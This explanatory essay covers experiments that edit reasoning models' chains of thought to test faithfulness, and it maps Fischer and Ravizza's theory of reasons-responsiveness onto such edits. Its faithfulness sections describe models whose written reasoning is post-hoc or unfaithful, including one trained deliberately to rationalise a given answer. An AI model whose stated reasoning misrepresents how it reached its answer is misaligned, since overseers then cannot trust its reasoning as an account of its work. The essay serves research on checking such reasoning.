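# Testing whether reasoning language models respond to reasons by editing their chain of thought

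## Reasoning models and how their reasoning is edited

Reasoning language models write out step-by-step text before they give an answer. To test how this text affects the answer, researchers stop the model partway, change a number or reword a sentence, let the model continue from the altered text, and see whether the final answer changes. These experiments bear on the practical question of whether people can trust the written reasoning as an account of how the model got its answer. They also bear on the philosophical question of whether the answer tracks reasons, changing when the reasons change but not when only the wording does. If it does, a further question is whether that is enough to call the process reflection, meaning attention to one's own beliefs, reasons or reasoning.

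### Language models and chains of thought

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next token. Tokens are the units into which software divides text. A common word is usually one token, while an invented word may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, partly at random, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

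Every token the model produces becomes input for the tokens after it. Most current models are transformers, networks with an attention mechanism that lets each step of the computation draw on earlier text and weigh some parts more than others. If the text so far contains "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072", the model is very likely to end its next sentence with 7.2%, and it doesn't need to redo the multiplication. The model also keeps no separate record of who wrote what. When it resumes from a given text, it builds its internal state from that text alone. The editing experiments all depend on this, because it means a researcher can insert a sentence the model never wrote and the model will continue as if it had written it.

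A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its final answer. Around 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt, the text a user supplies, asked for steps or showed examples of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference a chain of thought makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits up high before someone grinds it and stays dry before someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" at once and then explains why it fits. A model that writes one works through the lines, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean.

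Reasoning models write out a chain of thought without being asked to. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) defines them as language models that developers either train directly to write long chains of thought, using reinforcement learning, or distil from a model trained that way. In reinforcement learning, developers reward good outputs, such as a correct solution to a maths problem, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of reasoning that tended to precede a reward more likely. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Many of the editing experiments use small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download their weights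 and control exactly what text they receive.

### An edit, step by step

The procedure can be illustrated with an algebra question from Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Among an invented people, the Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians have at least four? The options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. The answer is 7.2%, since 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072.

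The researchers first collect the model's own reasoning on the original question. Lanham and colleagues worked before today's kind of reasoning model existed and prompted a 175-billion-parameter assistant model to think step by step. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. On this question, the model multiplied 24% by 30%, got 7.2%, and picked the matching option.

Later studies often keep only questions the model gets right. Von Recum and colleagues restricted their maths set to 600 problems that all nine of their models had solved, so that a wrong answer after an edit could be attributed to the edit rather than to the problem being too hard. This filter also removes problems at the limit of a model's ability, where the written steps may matter most.

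Researchers then split each chain into steps. Lanham and colleagues split chains into sentences, and the average chain had only four. Chains from reasoning models are usually much longer, and von Recum and colleagues split them at blank lines instead. They located each step by the share of the chain's characters up to that point. This let them edit at comparable places (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through) in chains of very different lengths.

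Then the researchers alter one step. In the television question, they changed 24% to 20% in the sentence about owners with four or more sets. A second language model wrote these mistakes, working from the original sentence and a few examples. The researchers estimated that it produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to 20% of the "mistakes" may have been harmless or made no sense.

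The researchers replace the original step with the altered one, keep the earlier steps, and delete everything after the edit. They put the result where the model's own reasoning belongs, without any sign that it was edited. In reasoning models, that place begins after a special marker that opens the reasoning. If the researchers had kept the later sentences, the text would still have contained the figure of 7.2%, and the model could have copied it.

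The text the model writes after such a restart is called the continuation. Restarted from the sentence containing 20%, the model wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%. No option matched 6%, and it chose 4.67%. The closest option was 7.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points from 6%, while 4.67% is 1.33 points away. Lanham and colleagues mistakenly describe 4.67% as the closest. The inserted 20% clearly led to the 6%, but the arithmetic does not explain why the model then chose 4.67% over the correct answer, 7.2%.

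Studies differ in how they obtain the final answer. Lanham and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning, then added a new message asking for the single most likely option. In a simpler version, the researcher shows the model a complete altered chain and asks for an answer in a new turn. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, object that a new turn encourages the model to solve the question again from scratch. They instead cut the chain right after the altered step and force the model to continue from there. This is an improvement, but they overstate it when they write that the model then cannot go back to the original question, because the question is still in the input and the model can use it at any point.

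The last step is to compare the answers with and without the edit, which takes more than one run. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the model can answer the same question differently on two runs even with no edit. On the set of algebra problems that includes the television question, Lanham and colleagues' model chose the right option only 43% of the time with its reasoning intact. A single switch from 7.2% to 4.67% therefore illustrates the method but is weak evidence that the edit caused the switch.

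The better comparison is between two distributions. Write Q for the question, r₁ to rᵢ for the reasoning steps up to the point of the edit, and r′ᵢ for the altered version of the last one. The researcher wants to compare

P(answer | Q, r₁, …, rᵢ) with P(answer | Q, r₁, …, r′ᵢ),

and estimates each by drawing many continuations and counting where they end up. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is an inadequate object of study for this reason, and restart the model 100 times from each point they examine. Von Recum and colleagues draw eight continuations per edit and report mainly whether a majority, at least five, reach the right answer. The choice of threshold makes a large difference. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten when left alone would get all eight runs right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so a demand for eight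 out of eight would often record damage where there was none. It would get at least five right more than 99% of the time.

Macar and colleagues also worry about inserting sentences that the model would not plausibly have written, which they call off-policy edits. For example, a model that has just read "24%" would rarely write "20%" on its own. They prefer to sample replacement sentences from the model until one has the wanted meaning. Inserting an off-policy sentence may test how a model handles text it didn't write more than how it uses its own.

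### Faithfulness and post-hoc reasoning

Most of these experiments are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues take this definition from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements for faithful reasoning. Each step should be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning and not on an ulterior factor, such as a hint in the prompt that gave the answer away. The reasoning should be complete, disclosing every critical cause of the answer, though not necessarily every internal computation. And it should be sound, meeting ordinary standards of good inference.

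The fourth condition, soundness, fits badly with the other three. Barez and colleagues write that it is not strictly required, since a model may really reason badly, but they then list all four conditions as jointly necessary. The television example shows why soundness is better left out. "The result is 6%, so the answer is 4.67%" is a poor inference, but it may accurately describe how the model got its answer.

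Jia and Mu make a more limited claim for their method. They measure how tightly the written text constrains what follows, and treat whether the text matches the model's internal computation as a separate question. Editing the text most directly tests text dependence, which means that the final answer changes when the text does. This is a weaker property than responding to reasons, because the answer can change whether or not the edit supplied a good reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data, so the choice of measure also matters in practice.

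This literature mainly contrasts faithful reasoning with post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the conclusion is already settled. The sugar-cube explanation is visibly post-hoc because the answer appears before the reasons. A chain of thought can also be post-hoc, even though it comes before the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced a model that reasons this way. They added the correct answer to every question, asked for plausible reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on ordinary chains of thought in that setting. If a model were told in advance that the answer to the television question was 7.2%, it could write the same line, 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and a reader couldn't tell from that line whether the model had calculated the answer or started from it.

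The order of the text therefore cannot show that the reasoning caused the answer. When the model writes its final answer, its input includes both the question and the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two possible routes. In the first, the prompt shapes the chain of thought, which then shapes the answer. In the second, information passes directly from the prompt to the answer, and the chain of thought has no effect. Both routes can produce the answer 7.2%. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide some direct evidence for the second route in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began, though much less reliably on a logic task where writing out the steps improved accuracy most.

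An edit separates the routes by making the reasoning disagree with the question. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes perfect step-by-step reasoning, in which the solution depends only on the written step, from perfect skip-step reasoning, in which it depends only on the original problem. If the question has 24% and the edited reasoning has 20%, step-by-step reasoning gives 6% and skip-step reasoning gives 7.2%. Without the edit both give 7.2%, so a chain of thought that looks correct throughout is poor evidence for either.

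A careful person would fit neither case. They would reread the question, see that the figure was wrong and return to 7.2%, which is also the answer that someone who never read the working would give.

Post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. Someone who does a sum in their head and then writes down the steps they took gives a true report of their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues similarly allow that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful and that reasoning produced before the conclusion may be unfaithful. They claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful when it precedes the conclusion.

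### Four kinds of edit

Researchers have used four broad kinds of edit. They cut the reasoning, for example by stopping it after the first sentence about televisions or removing one step, and see what the model answers from the rest. They corrupt it by inserting an error such as the 20%. They reword it, keeping every figure and inference, to check that the answer depends on the content and not the particular words. They also change the premises in the question itself, for example so that only 20% of television owners have four sets. A separate line of work has also used this last kind of edit, testing models on word problems with altered numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) surveys some of these tests.

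Corrupting a step in the reasoning and changing a premise in the question can involve the same change of number, but the model should change its answer only when the premise changes. If the question now gives 20%, then 6% is correct and the model has a good reason to change its answer. If only the reasoning gives 20%, the correct answer is still 7.2%, and a model that switches to 6% has followed the corrupted step instead of the question. A count of changed answers therefore means little unless we know, for each edit, whether the answer should have changed.

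The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a standard for that kind of pattern in their theory of moderate reasons-responsiveness, which describes how an agent's decision process must behave across altered circumstances for the agent to control its action. Meeting the standard would not settle whether a model is also reflecting. A pocket calculator always gives 6 for 20% of 30 and 7.2 for 24% of 30, but nobody thinks it is attending to its reasons.

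## Fischer and Ravizza's account of moderate reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza developed their standard to explain what kind of control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. They gave their fullest answer in the book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they call this control guidance control. An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

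A mechanism is the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. Roughly, it is reasons-responsive if the agent, acting through it, would sometimes act differently when the reasons were different. The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which rules out processes that someone else has planted in the agent without the agent's knowledge.

Responsibility requires more than guidance control. Someone who unknowingly serves a friend a poisoned drink controls the action but still has an excuse. Fischer and Ravizza cover such ignorance with a separate condition. On their working definition, which they take from Peter Strawson, responsible people are fitting targets for "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and respect. Fischer and Ravizza also distinguish responsibility from blame, since a person can be responsible for an action that deserves neither praise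 nor blame. They rely on this distinction when they answer their critics.

### Control without alternatives

It is natural to think that people control their actions only if they could have done otherwise. Fischer calls the ability to do otherwise regulative control. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A well-known argument concludes that if determinism is true, nobody can ever do otherwise. In that case, if responsibility requires regulative control, nobody is responsible for anything.

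Fischer and Ravizza don't think our view of ourselves as responsible should depend on what physicists discover about the laws of nature. They argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, which people can have even if determinism is true. This position, which Fischer calls semicompatibilism, leaves open whether determinism is compatible with the ability to do otherwise.

Their case relies on a kind of story that Harry Frankfurt introduced in a 1969 article. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, discusses a version by William Rowe about a man named Jones, who keeps some money. The Devil wants him to keep it and is watching him. If Jones were about to do anything else, he would first blush, furrow his brow, or show some unusual pattern of brain activity. The Devil would see the sign and make him keep the money. But Jones decides to keep it without any prompting,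 so the Devil does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would be if the Devil had never existed.

Such cases don't need an outside intervener. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer discusses Matthew, who sees a child struggling in the water and jumps in to save it. If Matthew had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. He deserves credit for the rescue because the guilt played no part in what he did.

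Rowe objects that Jones does have an alternative, because he has the power not to bring about the decision himself. Fischer replies that this alternative is too slight to matter. He asks the reader to imagine someone who has no alternatives at all and to suppose that this person is therefore not responsible. He then adds the possibility that the person involuntarily blushes and so triggers a surgeon's intervention. Fischer finds it hard to believe that this possibility could make the person responsible, though he concedes that this is an appeal to intuition and not a decisive argument. Rowe complains that Fischer has simply decided by definition which alternatives are substantial enough to count.

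If Fischer is right, Jones's responsibility depends only on what actually happened. Fischer (2012), in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, calls this an actual-sequence approach, on which responsibility doesn't require freedom to do otherwise, either at the time of the action or earlier.

The theory also depends on what people would have done in other circumstances. Facts about other circumstances can describe the actual process without implying that anyone could have brought those circumstances about. A wine glass locked in a padded safe is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody can get at it to drop it. Similarly, a person's deliberation may be responsive to reasons even if something would have prevented that person from acting on different ones.

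### Holding the mechanism fixed

Suppose Jones had had an excellent reason to return the money, such as a child's life depending on it. He would still have kept it, because the Devil would have intervened. This makes Jones look unresponsive to reasons, but only because the Devil's manipulation would have replaced the ordinary deliberation that actually led him to keep the money. Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask what Jones would have done if the reasons had been different and *the same kind of mechanism* had operated. If he had deliberated without the Devil's interference, he might well have returned the money.

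The result of the test depends on how we describe the mechanism. If we describe it as "the deliberation that ended in keeping the money", it can't operate unless Jones keeps the money, so nobody could pass. If we describe it as "whatever happens in Jones's brain", it includes the Devil's manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, admit that they have no worked-out theory of how to tell mechanisms apart. They use distinctions that seem natural, such as the one between ordinary practical reasoning and electronically manipulated reasoning, and ask readers to check that they apply them consistently. This is a serious gap, because a defender of the account who can choose the description after seeing the case can often get the verdict they want.

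Fischer had a model for holding the process fixed. In *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, an article of 1987, he draws an analogy with Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A lucky guess can be true, but it isn't knowledge. Nozick's explanation is that knowledge has to track the truth. Suppose someone believes a true proposition *p* and arrived at the belief by a method *M*. The person knows that *p* if two further conditions hold:

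- If *p* were false and the person used *M* to settle whether *p*, the person would not believe *p* by that method.
- If *p* were true and the person used *M* to settle whether *p*, the person would believe *p* by that method.

Nozick mentions the method to handle cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, her family would tell her that he was well, to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. So she would still hold the belief if it were false. Yet she knows that he is well, because she is looking at him, and looking at him would have revealed an illness. The lie her family would have told plays the same role here as the Devil does in the story about Jones.

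### Strong and weak responsiveness

Copying Nozick's first condition and putting reasons in place of truth gives what Fischer and Ravizza call strong reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism is strongly responsive if the following holds:

*If there were sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism operated, the agent would recognise that reason, choose to do otherwise because of it, and do otherwise.*

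"Would" refers to the circumstances most like the actual ones in which there is such a reason, so strong responsiveness doesn't require good sense in every conceivable situation. It is still too demanding a condition for responsibility, because people are sometimes weak-willed. Fischer imagines going to a basketball game when he has no reason to stay away. If he had had a sufficient reason to stay at home, it would have been a strict manuscript deadline, and he would have recognised the reason and gone to the game anyway. In the actual case he goes freely and is responsible for going, though his mechanism is not strongly responsive.

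The condition has even worse consequences for someone who does ignore a deadline. That person already has sufficient reason to do otherwise, so the condition applies to the actual situation, where they fail to respond. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, nobody could be responsible for acting against a reason they knew to be sufficient, which would excuse much ordinary wrongdoing.

Fischer and Ravizza first tried a much lower standard. A mechanism is weakly responsive if the following holds:

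*There is at least one possible scenario in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent does otherwise for that reason.*

The basketball fan passes easily. He would ignore a deadline, but he would stay at home if a ticket cost a thousand dollars.

Someone whose reasoning has badly broken down might also satisfy the weak condition. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who satisfies it because there is a circumstance in which he would have refrained from stealing. Suppose he would refrain only if the shop assistant were wearing a green hat. He would steal in front of a police officer or from a starving child, but he would see the hat as a compelling reason to stop. Few people would hold him responsible just because he would respond to the hat. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

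Fischer and Ravizza (1998, ch. 3, "Moral Responsibility for Actions") therefore propose a standard in between, moderate reasons-responsiveness. To define it, they separate the ability to recognise reasons from the ability to act on them, which the earlier definitions treat as one.

### Receptivity and reactivity

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and then into behaviour. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if and only if it is at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral. Strictly speaking, the agent recognises reasons, so calling a mechanism receptive means that the agent would recognise reasons while the mechanism was operating.

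Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate regular receptivity with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. If it had cost $5 million, you would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but at $6 million you would have seen no reason to refuse. Unless some story makes sense of this, your response to the $5 million price looks like a fluke, and it gives us little ground for holding you responsible for buying the $50 ticket.

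Regular receptivity requires that the scenarios in which the agent recognises sufficient reasons form an *understandable pattern*. Fischer and Ravizza explain this with an imaginary interview after the event, in which someone asks the agent about a range of cases and tries to make sense of the answers. The agent need only be disposed to give coherent answers, and doesn't have to be able to produce a theory on the spot. The regularity need not be perfect, since everyone makes mistakes, and Fischer and Ravizza say that how much to require is a matter of judgement.

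Fischer and Ravizza also require the pattern to be grounded, at least minimally, in reality, because a consistent pattern can still rest on a delusion. A man who believes that odd-numbered tickets are cursed will consistently refuse them, and an interviewer will soon be able to predict his answers. They require some of the reasons to be moral in order to exclude agents such as clever animals. A clever animal may respond regularly to treats and threats, but it isn't a fit target for resentment if it can't recognise anyone's claims on it as reasons.

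Reactivity has a much lower threshold than receptivity, for which one scenario was not enough. Reactivity requires only one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise because of it.

Fischer and Ravizza defend this asymmetry by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece". They hold that if an agent acting through a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, the agent can react to every such reason. Recognition is less uniform, because each reason takes its own knowledge and concepts to recognise. Someone may see that a high price is a reason not to buy a ticket without seeing that a friend's disappointment is one too. Acting on a recognised reason looks more like a single general ability.

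The theory uses this claim to hold weak-willed people responsible. The basketball fan would stay at home if the ticket cost a thousand dollars, so he can act on a reason. According to the claim, he could therefore have acted on the deadline too, and his failure to do so doesn't excuse him. If the claim is false, we can't infer from his response to the ticket price that he could have acted on the deadline.

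### Making a mechanism one's own

Someone could meet all these conditions because of another person's interference. Fischer and Ravizza describe Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants preferences that make her strongly opposed to it. The new preferences are responsive to reasons, and Mary would support abortion rights if she came to recognise a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think she isn't responsible for what she now does, because the mechanism that produces her actions isn't her own.

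An agent makes a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This requires three things:

- The agent sees their choices and actions as having effects in the world.
- The agent accepts being a fair target of the reactive attitudes for how they exercise this power in certain contexts.
- The agent bases this view of themselves, in an appropriate way, on evidence.

Children normally acquire these beliefs gradually as adults bring them up and hold them to account. Agents do not need to make a special act of commitment or approve of each decision separately. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) describes the condition as taking an attitude towards processes of a certain *kind*. Someone who has taken responsibility for ordinary deliberation therefore also owns the deliberation behind their future decisions.

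Ownership makes the theory historical, because two people with the same present dispositions can differ in responsibility if they acquired those dispositions differently. Michael Bratman doubts this, arguing that if the surgeon gives someone a set of desires that is highly responsive to reasons, she may have done wrong and still have created a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza answer that it matters how a person came to be connected to reasons, though they admit that intuitions about manipulation are unstable. They also allow that Mary could become responsible later, for example by learning about the operation and accepting its results.

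Alfred Mele attacks the subjective side of the condition with the example of Phil, who has become convinced that determinism is true and that nobody is ever really responsible. Phil still cares about other people and acts for reasons, but he no longer thinks he is a fair target of resentment. The theory implies that he isn't responsible for anything he does. Fischer and Ravizza at first accept this. They compare Phil to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where the boat goes.

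The comparison is weak, because the sailor's steering has no effect, whereas Phil knows his choices make a difference. Fischer later acknowledges this difference and says he would consider dropping the requirement that agents accept being fair targets of the reactive attitudes, while keeping the other two. Ownership would then mean little more than having a well-founded view that one's choices make a difference.

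### The agoraphobic and the fire

Mele's other example is Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him in his house for ten years. His family have tried persuasion and every kind of incentive, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of raging fires than of going out. If the house had caught fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. He is weakly reactive, because in that scenario he recognises a sufficient reason to leave and acts on it. If reacting to one sufficient reason to leave shows that he can react to any, he could have reacted to the wedding as well. Mele finds it hard to believe that Fred is responsible for staying at home, since he isn't responsible for having the phobia.

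Fischer and Ravizza accept that their theory makes Fred responsible, and they defend the result. A person with a truly irresistible urge could not have gone out for any reason, and neither could someone whose brain a manipulator was directly controlling. Fred could have gone out for an extreme enough reason, and they call him responsible to mark that difference. It doesn't follow that he is blameworthy, and they are not inclined to blame him. They suggest that needing such an extreme reason to move him could help explain why.

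This reply saves the definition by making "responsible" mean very little. Mele's worry also applies to the claim behind the definition. A fire gives Fred another reason to leave, but it also frightens him enough to overcome his other fear. His leaving because of a fire is therefore poor evidence that he could have left for the wedding, much as lifting a weight during a surge of adrenaline is poor evidence that someone can lift it normally.

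In his 2006 reply, Fischer says he could accept a stronger condition on reactivity, based on what he calls "spheres of responsiveness". Reacting to a reason in an outer-sphere scenario would not necessarily show enough responsiveness for responsibility. A fire would presumably belong in an outer sphere and a modest incentive in an inner one. He concedes that it may be hard to say where the borders are, but argues that the main parts of the theory would survive the change. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* goes further and argues that responsibility requires "regular reasons-responsiveness", a much stronger level of control than the one in Fischer and Ravizza's formulation.

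### Local blindness and the psychopath

Someone can also be receptive to reasons in general but unable to recognise a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he does not see your pain as a reason not to slap you in any circumstance in which his mechanism operates. His receptivity is otherwise normal, and he sometimes acts on the reasons he recognises, so he seems to satisfy the definition. But it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

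Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such a strange gap makes Tony's whole pattern of recognition unintelligible. But then the mechanism would fail the test on every occasion, and Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he can see why he shouldn't. The problem arises because they assess the mechanism as a whole, although Tony's excuse applies to only one reason.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. Fischer and Ravizza could say that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise any other, but this denies the obvious fact that people have blind spots. They could say instead that receptivity comes in types, so that anyone who can recognise one person's pain as a reason can recognise everyone's. This is plausible for Tony, but the problem returns if he is blind to pain of every kind and pain is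 the only reason against what he does. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a requirement that there be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, *the same reason* is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this requirement when he slaps you and meets it when he slaps Jessica, and both results are right.

The repair does not change the claim about reactivity, which *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes. The paper proposes a theory of how psychopaths act, on which receptivity divides into at least two subsystems, and argues that reactivity probably divides in the same way. A psychopath might respond promptly to anything that affects his own interests, and be able to say that cruelty is wrong, yet never be moved by that. Fischer and Ravizza's definition requires only one scenario in which he acts on a reason, and the reason need not be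 moral. A scenario in which he refrains from a theft for fear of prison would be enough. But if acting on self-interest and acting on morality are separate capacities, his fear of prison is no evidence that he could act on a moral reason.

A defender can say that this man doesn't recognise moral reasons and has only learned what other people call wrong. His defect would then be in receptivity, and he would fail the test for the right reason without any change to the account of reactivity. The paper answers that Fischer and Ravizza's own attempts to handle such concerns depend on internalism, roughly the view that people's reasons are tied to what can motivate them. Fischer and Ravizza want to stay neutral about the nature of reasons, so they can't easily use this reply. They could instead give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, since Fischer has said the basic theory can survive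 without it. They would then need to say which kinds of reasons an agent has to be able to act on, and would probably have to include moral ones.

### Rare errors

The psychopath fails to react to a whole class of reasons. Sripada raises the opposite sort of case in *The fallibility paradox* (2019). In his example, Fei is doing a somewhat demanding psychological task over many trials and is deeply committed to doing her best. The processes behind her responses are extremely reliable, but she is human and will occasionally make a mistake. If she gets each trial right with probability 0.999, the chance of at least one error in 5,000 trials is more than 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993).

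On the trial where she slips, Fei has sufficient reason to respond differently, and her process is excellent at recognising such reasons and acting on them. She is therefore reasons-responsive on that trial, as on all the others, and the theory implies that she is responsible for the error. Sripada thinks this is wrong, since she was trying as hard as she could and was bound to slip eventually. He argues that the theory is overinclusive because it treats the general reliability of the process as if it gave her control over each result.

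One reply, which Sripada discusses, is that a different mechanism operates on the trials that go wrong, perhaps a lapse of attention in place of attentive judgement. This is more plausible in some cases than in others, since some slips do have a distinct cause. But applying it to every failure to respond to a reason would undermine Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which requires cases in which the same mechanism could have responded and didn't. If every failure showed that a different, less responsive mechanism was at work, the weak-willed basketball fan would have the same excuse.

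They could also use the distinction they drew for Fred and say that Fei is responsible for the error but not blameworthy. This seems right about blame, but it doesn't explain how her slip differs from a careless person's. Plausibly, it differs because Fei was doing all she could to avoid the error, and moderate reasons-responsiveness doesn't measure effort.

### Testing a mechanism over time

Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism as it is at one moment, by considering how the agent would act through it in other possible circumstances. Vincent (2013), in *Blame, desert and compatibilist capacity*, argues that this can't justify blame, or practices such as retributive punishment that rest on people getting what they deserve. If I blame you for breaking a promise, the fact that you keep one in some possible world does little to justify the blame. Vincent proposes asking instead whether the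 mechanism responds to reasons often enough over a span of time in the actual world. Vincent intends this test to replace theirs and leave the rest of the theory unchanged.

A track record is easier to check than a set of possible worlds, and it seems a fairer basis for blaming someone. If you have usually kept your promises when it was inconvenient, I have good reason to say you could have kept this one.

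But a defender of the original test can reply that a person's record depends on which reasons they happen to have encountered. Someone who has never met a strong reason to change a habit has no record of responding to one, yet that doesn't seem to settle whether they could. The same problem arises for a person's first serious decision. In such cases we seem to need to ask what the person would have done, and the record is useful mainly as evidence for the answer. Vincent's test also has to count occasions on which the same kind of mechanism operated, so, like the original test, it faces the problem of telling mechanisms apart.

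The change does not help with Fei either, because her record is nearly perfect and she would still be responsible for her one mistake. It makes a large difference to Fred, whose ten years indoors despite all his family's appeals count heavily against him on Vincent's test. On Fischer and Ravizza's original test, he counts as reactive simply because he would leave if the house were on fire.

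## What an edit to the reasoning can and cannot test

Researchers can restart a language model from altered text as often as they like and count its answers. This lets them partly measure what the model would have done if the reasons had been different, whereas Fischer and Ravizza can only imagine what Fred would do if his house caught fire. To apply the theory this way, we have to decide what in the model corresponds to an action, a reason and a mechanism.

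### From the theory to a test

A few writers have discussed reasons-responsiveness in language models. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) cites Fischer and Ravizza in arguing that only agents whose actions express commitments can be morally responsible, and that language models, including reasoning models, are not such agents. Keshet argues that when a reasoning model generates several solutions and selects one, it selects by likelihood, agreement among the solutions or an outside score, not by weighing reasons as reasons.

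Keshet infers this from how the models work, without testing how their answers change. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions concern what a process would do if the reasons were different, so a description of its parts doesn't settle whether it meets them. Keshet could reply that to recognise a reason, a system must do more than produce the answer it supports, because the reason must mean something to the system itself. If that is right, editing experiments can show only that a system behaves as we would expect if it recognised reasons.

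*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) uses a much looser standard, under which a system is responsive to reasons if it can adjust its behaviour when it receives new information or reasons for action. A thermostat meets this standard, and so does a model that reads the inserted 20% in the television question and concludes 6%, because both adjust their behaviour to new information.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) doubts that anyone yet knows how to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's action or tell whether that mechanism is sensitive to reasons. He proposes judging a system instead by whether it changes its strategy appropriately when its own limitations change.

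No published study seems to have turned Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into a set of edits to a chain of thought. The mapping below is this text's own:

- The model's final answer corresponds to the action.
- A change in the facts that makes a different answer correct corresponds to a sufficient reason to do otherwise.
- The process that leads from the question, through the chain of thought, to the answer corresponds to the mechanism.

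A model gives evidence of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, if its reasoning takes account of the changed facts across many versions of a question, in a pattern that makes sense. It gives evidence of reactivity, the capacity to act on those reasons, if its final answer changes to match. A model that correctly worked out 6% in its reasoning but still answered 7.2% could be showing receptivity without reactivity, like the basketball fan who recognises his deadline and goes to the game anyway. The evidence for receptivity is weaker because it comes from the written reasoning, and researchers run these experiments partly to find out how far they can trust that reasoning.

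The theory is also an imperfect fit for these experiments, because *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes theories of this kind as claims about responsibility for *actions*, while most editing experiments examine answers to questions. An answer to an algebra question, such as 4.67%, is more like a belief than an action, and people wouldn't resent a model for giving it. Nozick's conditions for knowledge concern beliefs, so they arguably fit such answers better.

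The mapping leaves out Fischer and Ravizza's requirements that some of the reasons be moral and that the mechanism be the agent's own. A model could therefore pass every test below without being responsible for anything. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that people could once assume that anything able to reason could also be held to account, and that this assumption may not hold for language models.

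### What should happen under each edit

The table shows how we should expect a good reasoner to respond to each kind of edit to the television question, where the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%.

| Edit | Television example | Is there a good reason to change the answer? | Expected answer | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false step | The reasoning has 20%, but the question still has 24% | No | 7.2%, preferably after rejecting the 20% | The model followed the text against the question |
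| Reword a step | "0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072" becomes "24% of 30% comes to 7.2%" | No | 7.2% | The answer depends on the choice of words |
| Cut the reasoning short | The reasoning stops before the multiplication | No, because the question still gives both figures | 7.2%, if the model can finish without the missing steps | The model needed the missing steps |
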